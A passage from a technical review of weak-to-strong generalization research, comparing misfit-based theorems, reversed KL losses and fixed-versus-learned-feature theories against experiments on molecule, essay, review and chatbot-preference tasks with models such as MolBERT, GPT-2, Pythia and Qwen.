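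Cutting the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each produced the same reversal without any swap. The larger network had apparently learned the poorer representation. So a large misfit can accompany a large gain or a large loss, and we need some other reason to believe the student's representation is the better one.

Their tests on real data covered three kinds of regression task:

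- Molecules. The student was MolBERT, a model of BERT's size pretrained on molecular structures. The teachers were eight much smaller models with two layers and widths from 8 to 96, pretrained for two epochs instead of 100. They predicted solubility in water (the ESOL dataset), the energy released or absorbed when a molecule dissolves in water (FreeSolv), and how readily a molecule dissolves in fat (Lipop).
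- Essays. BERT learned from smaller BERT models to score essays by school students who were learning English. Each of six criteria, such as grammar and vocabulary, was a separate task.
- French reviews. CamemBERT-large, a French model with 335 million weights, learned to predict the ratings in reviews of public services. Its eight teachers came from the CamemBERT and FlauBERT families.

In every case they trained a linear layer on a frozen representation. They report that the gain followed the misfit on the molecule datasets, and that the essay and review plots largely showed the same trend.

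Their tables for the molecules show a looser relationship. In all 24 combinations of teacher and dataset, the student's error was higher than the teacher's error minus the misfit, so the misfit was larger than the gain and the simple inequality failed. The difference between misfit and gain was modest on Lipop, between 0.04 and 0.17, where the students' errors were between 1.07 and 1.24. On ESOL it ranged from 1.1 to 3.4, about as large as the students' errors.

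On ESOL, the supposed upper bound on the student's error was negative for four of the eight teachers, although a squared error can't be negative. Charikar and colleagues conclude that the error terms in their second theorem are not negligible on ESOL. Failed realizability is one possible cause. Another is the small number of molecules, about 1,100 in ESOL and 640 in FreeSolv. A linear layer with 768 inputs will partly fit chance patterns in such a small sample, which raises both the misfit and the student's error.

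### Choosing a teacher by its misfit

Even a loose inequality might be useful for ranking. To choose among several teachers, Charikar and colleagues suggest training a student on each one's labels and keeping the student with the smallest upper bound on its error. The theorem gives this bound as the teacher's error minus the student's misfit. The figures below are averages over three splits of the data.

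| Dataset | Width of the chosen teacher | Upper bound | Error of the chosen student | Lowest error of any student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 96 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ESOL | 96 | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| FreeSolv | 32 | −0.16 | 5.00 | 3.84 (teacher of width 64) |

The rule picked the best student on two datasets and the fourth best of eight on FreeSolv. Always choosing the widest teacher would have led to the same choice on the first two datasets and a slightly better result than the rule's on FreeSolv, with an error of 4.78.

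The full rankings lead to a similar conclusion. On Lipop, the rank correlation with the student's actual error is 0.93 for the upper bound and 0.76 for teacher width. On ESOL and FreeSolv, it is only 0.64 and 0.57 for the bound, but 0.93 on both for width. These figures are rough because each dataset has only eight teachers, but they give no sign that knowing the misfit adds much to knowing the teacher's size.

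The rule also has a practical weakness. It requires the teacher's true error, which has to be measured on correctly labeled examples, and anyone who has such examples can test the students on them directly.

### Classification with GPT-2

Mulgund and Pabbaraju made a similar comparison for classification, with the smallest GPT-2 model as the teacher and the three larger ones as students. They took the tasks from four datasets that Burns and colleagues had also used: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), SciQ (science questions), CosmosQA (questions about a story that require common sense) and Amazon Polarity (positive and negative product reviews). They trained only their mixture of 100 output layers, on the reversed KL loss, with ten random starts for each student.

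Every student had a lower test loss than its teacher. On all four datasets, larger students had a larger misfit and a lower test loss. The same pattern held on two image datasets with the older network AlexNet as the teacher. These results support the qualitative claim that students gain more when they differ more from their teacher.

These experiments gave less support to the quantitative claim that the gain equals the misfit. The misfit was consistently larger than the gain, though the two had been nearly equal on synthetic tasks with the same training method.

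Mulgund and Pabbaraju blame failed realizability partly because their students had a substantial test loss even when trained on correct labels. That loss is only suggestive, since cross-entropy also stays above zero if some questions have no certain answer or if the training data are limited. They got better evidence by replacing the true test labels with the predictions of the best strong model, which they had trained on correct labels, and measuring the losses of teacher and student against those predictions. The new target is in the student's class by construction, and gain and misfit then agreed much more closely.

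This result supports the diagnosis, because changing the target would probably not have helped so much if the problem had been poor optimization or too few output layers. But with the new target, the experiment tests whether the student is closer than its teacher to the best strong model, not whether it is closer to the truth.

Measuring error against the best student instead of the truth can change the answer. For the teacher (1, 1) from the earlier table, the student's error against the truth is 1 higher than the teacher's. Against the best student, (0, 0), the teacher's error is 2 and the student's is 1, so the gain is 1, equal to the misfit. Under this measure, the teacher's correct answer on the second input counts as a mistake.

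The theorem holds for every target in the student's class, including targets that have nothing to do with the task. Close agreement after the substitution therefore shows that training came near the best fit to the teacher's labels, as the theorem requires, but not that the misfit predicts improvement on the true labels. If the best strong model is far more accurate than the teacher, a student that moves toward it will usually move toward the true labels too, but this depends on the two models and has to be checked separately.

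### Misfit and overconfidence

For classification, the gain and the misfit can also be compared without any assumption about the student's class. The comparison starts from an identity in Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*. Each possible answer to a question has a log ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's. The gain in cross-entropy is the average of these log ratios, weighted by how likely each answer is to be correct.

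The reversed KL misfit is an average of the same log ratio, but weighted by the student's own probabilities:

gain = average over *x* of Σ *G*(answer) log(*S*(answer)/*T*(answer))

misfit = average over *x* of Σ *S*(answer) log(*S*(answer)/*T*(answer))

So the misfit is the gain the student would have if its probabilities were accurate. The two are equal when the student is right exactly as often as its probabilities imply, including on the questions where it disagrees with its teacher.

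Suppose that on a group of yes-or-no questions, the teacher gives each answer a probability of 0.5 and the student gives one answer 0.9. The misfit is about 0.37. If the student's preferred answer is correct 90% of the time, the gain is also 0.37. At 75% correct the gain drops to about 0.04, and at 70% it is negative, even though 70% is still well above chance.

Overconfidence could therefore explain part of what Mulgund and Pabbaraju found, particularly because the reversed loss allows a student to be more confident than its teacher. If the best strong model is overconfident on the same questions, replacing the true labels with its predictions would shrink the discrepancy in this case too.

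These formulas apply to any pair of classifiers, including fully fine-tuned ones. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is therefore a good clue to whether misfit will equal gain in language models. In their paper on capabilities and limitations, Yao and colleagues measured calibration for GPT-2 and Pythia models trained to tell harmless chatbot replies from harmful ones. Larger students tended to be worse calibrated. If they were overconfident, as large networks often are, their misfit would exceed their gain.

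### Training with the reversed loss

The theorem for classification requires the reversed KL loss, so researchers have also tested whether that loss produces better students. This is a weaker test of the theorem than comparing gain with misfit, because a loss can work well for unrelated reasons.

Yao and colleagues tested reversed losses on two reward-modeling datasets, CAI-Harmless for harmlessness and part of HH-RLHF for helpfulness. They used 4,000 examples for each stage and averaged their results over three runs. With GPT-2 models, reverse KL gave a more accurate student than standard KL in all 12 combinations of dataset, teacher and student. With Pythia models, the reversed losses did better in only 7 of 12. They suggest that the Pythia teachers were less noisy, which left less for the reversed loss to correct.

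In both families, students trained on reversed losses did at least as well as their teachers in 10 of 12 settings. Yao and colleagues present this as support for their version of the misfit theorem, but the support is weak because the theorem concerns loss and they report accuracy.

Their intuitive explanation for the benefit is that standard KL makes the student match the teacher's whole distribution, including unreliable probabilities for unlikely answers, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on the answers the teacher favors. But their tasks have only two answers, so there is no long list of unlikely ones to ignore, and any benefit must come from how the loss treats the teacher's confidence in one answer over the other.

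Xu and colleagues trained all the weights of GPT-2 and Qwen models with reverse cross-entropy, a relative of this loss. Reverse cross-entropy equals reverse KL plus the entropy of the student's prediction, so minimizing it favors confident predictions. A student free to give any output would minimize it by assigning probability 1 to the teacher's preferred answer, even if the teacher gave that answer a probability of only 0.51. Training with this loss is therefore similar to training on hardened labels, with more weight on the examples where the teacher is confident.

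That explains one of their results. They pulled the teacher's probabilities toward one half without changing which answer had the higher probability, so that at the most extreme setting a label of 0.9 became 0.5004. Students trained with reverse cross-entropy stayed accurate, while those trained with standard cross-entropy quickly lost accuracy.

On ordinary teacher labels, the advantage of reverse cross-entropy depended on the dataset. It gave higher accuracy than the standard loss for all six teacher–student pairs on HH-RLHF, but for only one of six on CAI-Harmless. A combined loss, which uses the reversed version only where the teacher is unsure, beat standard cross-entropy for all 12 pairs, by 0.03 to 3.2 percentage points. These results are useful for training, but they don't favor the misfit theorem in particular, because the theorem gives no reason for the benefit to depend on how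 sure the teacher is.

### Students with all weights trained

The table lists which weights each group trained and whether it compared gain with misfit. Neither paper by Yao and colleagues specifies which language-model weights they trained. They probably trained all the weights, because both papers used one pass over 4,000 examples with a learning rate of 0.00001, which is typical of full fine-tuning and would hardly change a newly added output layer.

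| Experiment | Student weights trained | Gain compared with misfit |
|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues, all tasks | Output layer | Yes |
| Mulgund and Pabbaraju, all tasks | 100 output layers | Yes |
| Yao and colleagues on capabilities and limitations, synthetic tasks | Output layer | Yes |
| Yao and colleagues on capabilities and limitations, GPT-2 and Pythia | Not specified, probably all | No, accuracy and calibration |
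| Yao and colleagues on reversed losses, GPT-2 and Pythia | Not specified, probably all | No, accuracy |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-2 and Qwen | All | No, test loss and accuracy |

No published test from 2026 or earlier seems to compare gain with misfit for students known to have had all their weights trained. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of large language model theory, still presents the misfit inequality as a result about convex classes.

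Xu and colleagues come closest, since their theory covers the fully fine-tuned students they trained. They tested it by splitting the students' test loss into bias, the error that remains after averaging over training runs, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. Bias made up most of the loss, and larger students improved mainly by reducing it. But in the example where their theory guarantees a gain, the gain comes from variation between teachers, so that variation may explain only a small part of the improvement in these models.

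Full fine-tuning probably makes realizability more plausible, because the best function in a larger class should be closer to the target. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's probes were less accurate than the fully fine-tuned models of Burns and colleagues, which fits this expectation. But the same flexibility brings back the problems of convexity and copying.

Without convexity and realizability, the theory only limits how far the student's error can differ from the teacher's. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* that the difference is at most of the order of the square root of the misfit. Their result covers KL divergence and many other measures of the difference between probability distributions, and it holds however the student was trained.

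For squared distances, the triangle inequality gives a version with no unknown constant, in which the square roots of the student's and teacher's errors differ by at most the square root of the misfit. If the teacher's error is 0.2 and the misfit is 0.01, the student's error can be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.30. The gain could be about eight times the misfit, or the student could be worse than its teacher by about ten times the misfit.

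Accuracy on yes-or-no questions allows a more direct check, because exactly one of the student and teacher is right whenever they disagree. If they disagree on a share *m* of the questions and the student is right in a share *q* of those cases, the gain in accuracy is *m*(2*q* − 1). A student that disagrees on 15% of the questions and is right in two thirds of those cases gains 5 percentage points. The gain equals the disagreement only if the student is right every time they disagree.

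## Fixed representations against representations that move during fine-tuning

Most weak-to-strong theories keep the student's representation fixed and train only the layer on top of it. Burns and colleagues trained all the weights of their language-model students, so the weak labels could change the features as well as the output layer. If the weights barely move, the network stays close to a linear model, and much of the fixed-feature theory still applies. If they move further, weak labels can create, improve or damage features, and a theory has to describe those changes.

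### Why most theories freeze the features

Fixing the features turns training into linear regression. Let each row of a matrix *H* hold the features of one training example, and let *y*<sub>T</sub> be the list of the teacher's labels. With squared loss and a penalty λ on large weights, the best output weights are

*w* = (*H*ᵀ*H* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *H*ᵀ*y*<sub>T</sub>

where *I* is the identity matrix. This solution is unique, gradient descent can find it from any starting point, and it is linear in the labels. If the teacher's labels are the correct ones plus some errors, *y*<sub>T</sub> = *y* + *e*, then the student's weights are the ones it would have learned from *y* plus the ones it would have learned from *e* alone. A theorist can therefore work out separately how much of the truth the student misses and how much of the teacher's error it absorbs.

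When the features move, *H* depends on the labels. The teacher's errors change the features, and the network then uses the changed features to fit both the errors and the truth, so the two contributions no longer simply add together.

The linear setting allows a detailed analysis, as Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) show in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their first model, teacher and student are linear regressions on the same *p* features. Each uses the smallest weights that fit its training labels exactly, and the student trains on *m* new examples labeled by the teacher. The student therefore learns only the part of the teacher's weights that lies in the span of those *m* inputs. If *m* is at least *p*, the inputs span every direction and the student copies its teacher. If *m* is smaller, the student loses part of the teacher's weights, and that part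 contains both correct information and error.

Whether the loss helps depends on which directions contain the truth and which contain the error. On average, the student keeps a larger share of the directions in which the inputs vary most. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the student keeps the same share of the truth as of the error, and there is no gain. Zeinalpour and Najafi assume instead that the *i*-th largest variance is *i*<sup>−α</sup>, that the teacher had fewer examples than features, and that its training labels were noisy. When *m* grows in proportion to *p* and α is between 1 and 2, the student outperforms its teacher for every *m* below *p*. When α is between 2 and about 2.41, the student outperforms its teacher only if *m* is above a threshold.

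The second model gives the student more random features than the teacher. When there are fewer labels than student features, a gain occurs only if the number of labels is within a bounded range. When there are fewer student features than labels, a gain requires more than a certain number of student features, and extra labels help.

Features stay fixed in both models, and the paper's simulations use the same linear models. For language models, Zeinalpour and Najafi cite distillation experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which the gain disappeared once the student had seen enough teacher-labeled examples. This result agrees with the predicted upper limit on labels but doesn't test the threshold formulas.

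A fixed representation can still reflect pretraining. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) models a pretrained student as a linear network whose features are stretched along one learned direction. If ζ is the correlation between this direction and the target, the student's error minus the teacher's is Δ − ζ²*B*, where Δ is the difference without pretraining and *B* is never negative. A correlation of 0.5 therefore gives a quarter of the benefit of a perfect one. But ζ is fixed in this formula, so it can't describe cases where weak labels improve or degrade the features.

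### When full fine-tuning is nearly linear

Between a linear probe and unrestricted fine-tuning there is an intermediate case, the linearized regime or lazy training. All the weights move, but so little that a straight-line approximation describes the effect. If θ₀ are the pretrained weights and δ is the change that fine-tuning makes, then

*f*(*x*; θ₀ + δ) ≈ *f*(*x*; θ₀) + *g*(*x*)·δ

Here *g*(*x*) lists how fast the output changes with each weight at the start of training. It acts as a fixed set of features, so fitting δ is linear regression again.

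This is still very different from a linear probe, because the student has one feature for each weight in the network, or 110 million for BERT. The student's class is nearly convex, as the misfit theorem requires, but the student has far more features than a typical dataset has labels, so it can usually fit every weak label. Any gain then has to come from how it behaves on new inputs, as in Wu and Sahai's model.

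The approximation leaves out terms of order δ² and higher, which describe how *g* changes. A network with two weights is enough to show when these terms matter. Its output is *abx*, where *b* produces the feature, *a* is the output weight, and *x* = 1.

| Starting weights | Increase in each weight | True change in output | Linear approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = *b* = 1 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
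| *a* = *b* = 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| *a* = *b* = 10 | 0.149 | 3.00 | 2.98 |

The last two rows show the same change in output. The approximation misses a third of that change in the network with small starting weights, but less than 1% in the network with large ones.

The approximation fails once the weights have moved far enough to change the slopes in *g* noticeably. High learning rates, long training and labels far from the model's initial predictions all make this more likely. So does a new output layer with random weights, because the initial predictions are then unrelated to the task. In a wide network, each weight can move less because the change is spread across many weights, but width alone doesn't guarantee that the approximation holds, since the scale of the weights and the learning rate also matter.

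There is no general rule for whether a large language model's representations stay fixed or move during fine-tuning. Moniri and Hassani write that fine-tuning of large pretrained models often stays in the linearized regime, citing Wei and colleagues (2022) and Malladi and colleagues (2023), but add that it can go beyond this regime in practice. Burns and colleagues initialized the two outputs of their language-task students from the pretrained weights for the tokens "0" and "1" rather than from random values, which may favor linearity.

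A direct test would train a student by ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, train its linearized version on the same labels, and compare the gains. If the gains matched, fixed-feature theories could describe full fine-tuning, with *g* in place of *h*.

### What weak labels do to the features

Burns and colleagues compared linear probes trained on the large model's final layer before and after fine-tuning. They used a subset of their language tasks and averaged the accuracies over them.

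| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the pretrained model, correct labels | 72% |
| Full fine-tuning on weak labels, then a linear probe with correct labels | 78% |
| Full fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

They also trained a probe and a fully fine-tuned model on weak labels alone. Both did worse than their counterparts with correct labels.

The difference between 72% and 82% means that a linear probe cannot fully extract the answers from the pretrained final layer. For these tasks, realizability therefore fails for probes on that layer, or at least there was too little training data to find the right probe. Burns and colleagues tested only the final layer, so an earlier layer might have done better.

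Fine-tuning on weak labels closed 60% of the difference, although some of those labels were wrong. Part of this improvement is unsurprising because the student's answers are a linear function of its final features, so a probe trained on enough correct labels should be at least about as accurate as the student. But the probe was noticeably more accurate, so the fine-tuned features supported better answers than the student gave, and the weak labels had left its output layer biased. Burns and colleagues compare this to a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) that models trained on biased labels can give very biased answers while the correct concept remains easy to extract from their features.

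A less interesting possibility is that the probe combined the student's answers with information already in the pretrained features. A control could test this by adding the student's output to the pretrained representation as one extra feature and training a probe on the result. If that probe also reached 78%, there would be little reason to think fine-tuning had improved the features in any other way. None of the five comparisons includes this control.

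The result also doesn't show whether the students left the linearized regime. In that regime each feature moves only slightly, but the changes can align and add up to a large effect on the output, and a probe can detect the combined change. A theory with a strictly frozen representation, however, can't explain the improvement, because a probe would find the same features before and after training.

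The probe used correct labels, so the 78% does not count as a weak-supervision result. Burns and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning on weak labels to make the concept easier to extract, then extracting it with a probe-based weak-to-strong method. The second step would have to find the better output layer without correct labels, which is the original problem in a smaller space.

### How far frozen features can go

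Burns and colleagues also repeated their weak-to-strong experiments with linear probes as both teachers and students, training each for 200 passes over the data. Accuracy was lower than with full fine-tuning, but the trends across teacher and student sizes looked similar. They used probes to try out ideas quickly, and first got positive results with the auxiliary confidence loss in this setting.

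Frozen features also produced gains on images. The teacher, AlexNet, labeled ImageNet pictures with 56.6% accuracy. The students were linear probes on two stronger networks that had learned from images without labels.

| Student | Accuracy with weak labels | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO with a ResNet-50 network | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO with a ViT-B/8 network | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

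A student can beat its teacher without changing its features, so it is right to look for a cause of the gain that doesn't depend on such changes, as theories with frozen features do. But similar trends in performance gap recovered (PGR) can correspond to very different gains in accuracy. Suppose a teacher is 66% accurate. A probe with a ceiling of 72% has a PGR of 0.5 if it reaches 69%, a gain of 3 points. A fully fine-tuned student with a ceiling of 82% needs to reach 74% for the same PGR, a gain of 8 points.

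If fine-tuning on weak labels mainly damaged useful pretrained features, methods that protect those features should help. Burns and colleagues tried several:

- They trained a linear probe first and then all the layers. The idea is that a sensible output layer at the start spares the features from large early changes.
- They used LoRA, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a low rank. They varied the rank.
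- They increased weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to keep a network from fitting its labels too closely.
- They averaged the student's weights over the course of training.

None of these methods improved significantly on ordinary fine-tuning. The experiments were preliminary and not carefully tuned, and some of the methods protect features only loosely. LoRA, for example, limits the rank of a weight change but not its size, so the representation can still move far. The results are still consistent with the probe comparison. If the fine-tuned features are good and the output layer is biased, protecting the features doesn't address the bias.

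### Theories in which the features move

In several theories, the student can now learn features from weak labels. Three of them represent a feature as a direction in the input space. A unit with weights *w* computes a function of *w*·*x*, where *x* is the input, and it learns a feature by turning *w* toward the target direction. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between *w* and the target direction, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

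The difficulty of finding a direction depends on the target function's information exponent. For normally distributed inputs, this is roughly the lowest degree of trend in the function. It is 1 for *z*, 2 for *z*² − 1, and 3 for *z*³ − 3*z*, which has no overall linear or quadratic trend. If the exponent is *k*, the gradient's pull toward the target direction is proportional to the current alignment with it raised to the power *k* − 1. A random direction in 1,000 dimensions typically has an alignment of about 0.03, so the pull is at full strength for an exponent of 1 but about a thousandth of that for an exponent of 3. Pretraining can help greatly when the exponent is high by providing a better starting direction.

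#### Adding one feature while keeping others

In Moniri and Hassani's third mechanism, the student already has the hard feature before fine-tuning. The target is the sum of an easy function of one direction, with exponent 1, and a hard function of another direction, with a higher exponent. Their example is conversation in an unfamiliar language, where vocabulary and grammar are easy to learn but specific to the task, while logical reasoning is hard to learn but useful for many tasks.

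The teacher and student are two-layer networks. The teacher starts from random weights and takes one gradient step on correct labels, which gives its first layer some alignment with the easy direction and none with the hard one. The student starts with the hard direction in its first layer, as if from pretraining, and takes one gradient step on the teacher's labels. By Theorem 11, the student's first layer is then aligned with both directions.

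In this setup, the weak labels supply only the easy feature, and the student's advantage comes entirely from its starting weights. The theorem covers a single step, and Moniri and Hassani note that excessive training on the teacher's labels could make the student forget the hard direction. The theorem also concerns alignment in the first layer, with the output weights fixed, so it doesn't prove that the student predicts more accurately than the teacher. The paper contains no language-model experiment.

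Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, follow training over many steps and assume less about the student's starting weights. Their target is a reward that sums contributions from several tasks, each depending on one direction in the input space. The student is a two-layer network with a separate group of units for each task. For the task being taught, the student's starting weights don't contain the right direction, but they lie almost entirely in a subspace that does. This subspace has *s* dimensions, fewer than the *d* dimensions of the full input space. The teacher is a small network that has already learned this one task well.

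The training procedure has two unusual parts:

1. The student generates the inputs itself, and nearly all of them lie in the smaller space.
2. The teacher's output *r*, limited to a small range, becomes the label *r*e<sup>*r*</sup>. For the symmetric target functions that the theorem covers, this makes the pull toward the target proportional to the alignment itself instead of a higher power of it.

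By Theorem 1, a fixed share of the relevant units align closely with the target after about *s*<sup>3/2</sup> steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, and this number of steps doesn't depend on *d*. By Proposition 2, units for other tasks nearly keep their directions if they overlap little with the taught task's space and if those tasks have more units, a smaller weight in the reward, or both.

In a simulation with *d* = 1,024 and *s* = 128, the units that started with enough alignment reached an alignment of about 0.95 within 10,000 steps, and the second task's units stayed at about 1.0 with their own feature. For comparison, Awano and Suzuki trained the same kind of student on correct labels with inputs from the whole space. After 20 million steps, the relevant units had not converged, and many of the second task's units had turned toward the first task's feature, reaching an alignment of about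 0.8.

The advantage in this comparison comes from the information the student has about where to find the solution, not from weak labels being better than correct ones. The two runs differ in their inputs and label transformations as well as in their labels. A perfect teacher would also satisfy the assumptions of Theorem 1, so correct labels should work at least as well with the same inputs and transformation.

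The theorem also doesn't establish a gain on the task being taught, because the student's guaranteed alignment error can't fall below a level that includes the teacher's own alignment error. Awano and Suzuki count the student as stronger because it learns the taught task and also keeps abilities that the specialized teacher never had. This is a sensible meaning of "stronger", but it differs from what PGR measures on a single language task.

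#### Starting close enough to the target

In the third model, pretraining finds a rough version of the target feature itself. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a target that depends on one direction and has an information exponent of at least 3. The inputs vary most along one direction, which principal component analysis, standing in for pretraining, finds without labels. The student starts from that direction and then takes one gradient step per weakly labeled example.

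A student that starts from a random initialization and trains on a number of examples proportional to the dimension learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. Yao and colleagues adapt this result from Jones-McCormick and colleagues (2025). If the student starts close enough to the target, the gradient moves it toward the truth despite the teacher's bias. For three example functions, the proof gives this region a radius between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees. In simulations, the region extended to about 50 degrees.

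Let *D*<sub>0</sub> be the squared distance from the target to the edge of this region, and let *q* be a number slightly below 1. After *n* steps in high dimensions, the student's expected squared distance from the target is at most about

*q*<sup>*n*</sup>*D*<sub>0</sub> + (1 − *q*<sup>*n*</sup>)*D*<sub>∞</sub>

The first term shrinks with training, while the second approaches a floor, *D*<sub>∞</sub>. Part of this floor comes from the randomness of the gradient steps, and another part, 2φ²/μ², comes from the teacher. Here φ bounds how much the teacher's bias can change the average gradient, and μ measures how strongly the correct gradient pulls toward the target.

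This bound guarantees that the student ends up closer to the target than the teacher is only if the teacher lies outside the region. At the teacher's own direction, the loss on its labels and the gradient are both zero. Putting this into their Theorem 3.3 shows that a teacher inside the region is at most φ/μ from the target, so the floor of the student's bound is at least twice the teacher's squared distance. Yao and colleagues argue that a weak teacher can't be assumed to lie inside the region, but the theorem doesn't establish how often real teachers fall outside it.

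Theirs is also the only one of these theories of moving features tested on language models. They took 154 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, and trained a student from each on labels from teachers such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B. The tasks were to judge which of two chatbot replies was more harmless or more helpful. Students from the earliest checkpoints, such as the first 15 or so of Pythia, did not beat their teacher. Students from later checkpoints did, and their accuracy eventually leveled off.

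This is good evidence that weak-to-strong gains depend on pretraining. It is weaker evidence for a theory in which features change during fine-tuning, because the reported accuracies come from a linear head on a frozen network. Students would also improve with better pretrained features under a theory that keeps features fixed.

#### Learning features from scratch

Oh and colleagues' model, which has a linear teacher and a ReLU student, includes no pretraining. The student starts from small random weights, so it has to learn all its features from the weak labels.

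The linear teacher cannot use the hard signal because the signal can appear with either sign. An input of one class may contain the vector *v* or −*v*, and a linear model that responds positively to one must respond negatively to the other. The ReLU student can use some of its units for *v* and others for −*v*. It learns both from inputs that also contain an easy signal, which allows the teacher to label them correctly.

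For datasets that are small relative to the noise, the outcome depends on the quantity

*R* = *n* *p*² |*v*|⁴ / (σ⁴*d*)

where *n* is the number of weak labels, *p* the share of inputs with both kinds of signal, |*v*| the length of the hard signal, σ the noise level and *d* the dimension. Theorem 3.4 states that the student's test error is close to zero if *R* is large enough. If *R* is below a certain constant, the error is at least 0.12 times the share of inputs that contain only hard signals. Doubling the strength of the hard signal therefore has the same effect on *R* as 16 times as many labels.

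In Oh and colleagues' simulation, 30% of the inputs contained only hard signals. A teacher that guesses on these inputs should be about 85% accurate, and theirs reached 85.1%. With 75 weak labels, *R* is about 0.5, and the student stayed close to its teacher. With 2,000, *R* is about 13.5, and the student surpassed its teacher. With 20,000, the student entered a different regime, where its gain depended on early stopping.

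They also built a task from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They dimmed digits 4 through 9 to 2% of their brightness, surrounded every digit with noise, and paired even digits with even digits and odd with odd. The networks had to tell even pairs from odd ones. The teacher had one hidden layer, and the student was a convolutional network.

| Weak labels | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy |
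|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% |

The gain rises and then falls, in line with the theory. But the standard deviation of the student's accuracy across the five runs was 1.2 to 4 points, so the later decline in particular is uncertain. The experiment is also weak evidence about language models, because a student that is a language model starts with features learned from far more data than any fine-tuning set provides.

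### The distance to a transformer

The four theories differ in what they assume about the start of training and in what they prove.

| Theory | Features at the start | Training on weak labels | What the theorem bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moniri and Hassani, third mechanism | Hard direction already present | One gradient step | Alignment of the first layer |
| Awano and Suzuki | Smaller space that contains the target | Many steps, inputs from the student | Alignment of the first layer |
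| Yao and colleagues on pretraining | Direction close to the target | Many steps, one new example each | Distance from the target direction |
| Oh and colleagues | Random | Many steps on a fixed dataset | Test error |

None of the models has attention, many layers or text as input. Three of them use normally distributed inputs, and the fourth uses three patches of signals and noise. These simplifications make the proofs possible, and some may not matter much.

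All four papers train the features and keep the mapping from features to output fixed. Moniri and Hassani, Awano and Suzuki, and Oh and colleagues train only the first of two layers, while Yao and colleagues adjust one direction inside a known function. A linear probe does the reverse, and full fine-tuning trains both the features and the output layer. Awano and Suzuki describe what could go wrong if the output layer were trained too. Their teacher's labels carry no information about the other tasks, so fitting the output layer to them would push the weights for those tasks to zero and leave the preserved features unused.

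Burns and colleagues' probe comparison suggests a similar problem in language models, because the fine-tuned features supported better answers than the student's output layer gave. A theory with a fixed output layer can explain how weak labels improve features, but not why the student's answers remain worse than those features allow.

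## Tests of what frozen features, expansion and latent concepts predict

Some theories predict the student's performance from quantities other than misfit, such as the overlap between the two models' features, the similarity between examples that the teacher gets right and wrong, or the teacher's own error. One theory predicts that training on weak answers will damage the student. Researchers ran several of the tests only on linear probes, so it is unclear whether the predictions hold after full fine-tuning.

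### Overlap between the two models' features

The most direct evidence on full fine-tuning comes from a theory that assumes frozen features. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) models the teacher and the student as linear probes and predicts how far the student's outputs will be from the strong ceiling's. If the ceiling is nearly perfect, this prediction gap almost equals the student's error.

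Let *y* be the list of correct labels for the student's *n* training examples. For each model, a matrix takes such a list and keeps the part that the model can fit with its principal features, which are the ones that a sample of this size estimates reliably. Call the matrices *P*<sub>T</sub> for the teacher and *P*<sub>S</sub> for the student. By Theorem 3.8, for large samples,

prediction gap ≈ (1/*n*) ‖*P*<sub>S</sub>(*I* − *P*<sub>T</sub>)*y*‖²

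The term (*I* − *P*<sub>T</sub>)*y* is the part of the correct labels that the teacher misses. Multiplying by *P*<sub>S</sub> keeps only the part of the teacher's error that the student's principal features can express. The student copies that part and avoids the rest on new inputs.

In a toy example from the paper, each model has one useful feature and a very large number of pure-noise features. The student's useful feature is the correct label itself, and the teacher's is a noisy version whose squared correlation with the label is 0.6. The teacher's error is then 0.4 and the student's is 0.16, although the student fits the teacher's training labels almost exactly. It uses the noise features to memorize the leftover errors, and those features have almost no effect on new inputs.

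The formula requires the correct labels. To avoid this, Xue and colleagues use the norm ‖*P*<sub>S</sub>(*I* − *P*<sub>T</sub>)‖, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any list of labels. The squared norm times the average squared label is an upper bound on the prediction gap. In the toy example this bound is 0.4, the same as the teacher's error, so it doesn't guarantee any gain. A second bound in the paper is exact in this example but also requires the strong ceiling's error. Their experiments therefore test whether the norm rises and falls with the student's error, not whether the bound is tight.

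They fixed one student in each experiment and varied the teacher:

- On the three molecule datasets that Charikar and colleagues used, the student was MolBERT and the teachers were 150 small transformers. Only the output layer was open to training.
- On two sets of moral judgments from the ETHICS benchmark, the student was NV-Embed-v2, a language model that turns text into vectors, and the teachers were 22 other models of this kind. These were linear probes too.
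- On SciQ, Amazon Polarity and Cosmos QA, the student was Qwen-7B and the teachers were 28 smaller language models. Here Xue and colleagues trained all the weights, following Burns and colleagues' procedure.

Full fine-tuning has no fixed representation to put into the formula, so the experiments used the pretrained models' activations, normalized layer by layer, and kept the coordinates that varied most across the data. Final-layer features alone worked less well. The reported Spearman (rank) correlation between the norm and the student's error was strong in all three experiments. The norm also predicted the error better than model size did. Among the smaller teachers on Cosmos QA, the number of activation coordinates predicted the student's error poorly, but the norm still tracked it.

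So a number computed from pretrained features can still rank the results of full fine-tuning. But the experiment only used it to rank teachers for one student, Qwen-7B. Testing whether it can also rank students would require fixing the teacher and varying the student.

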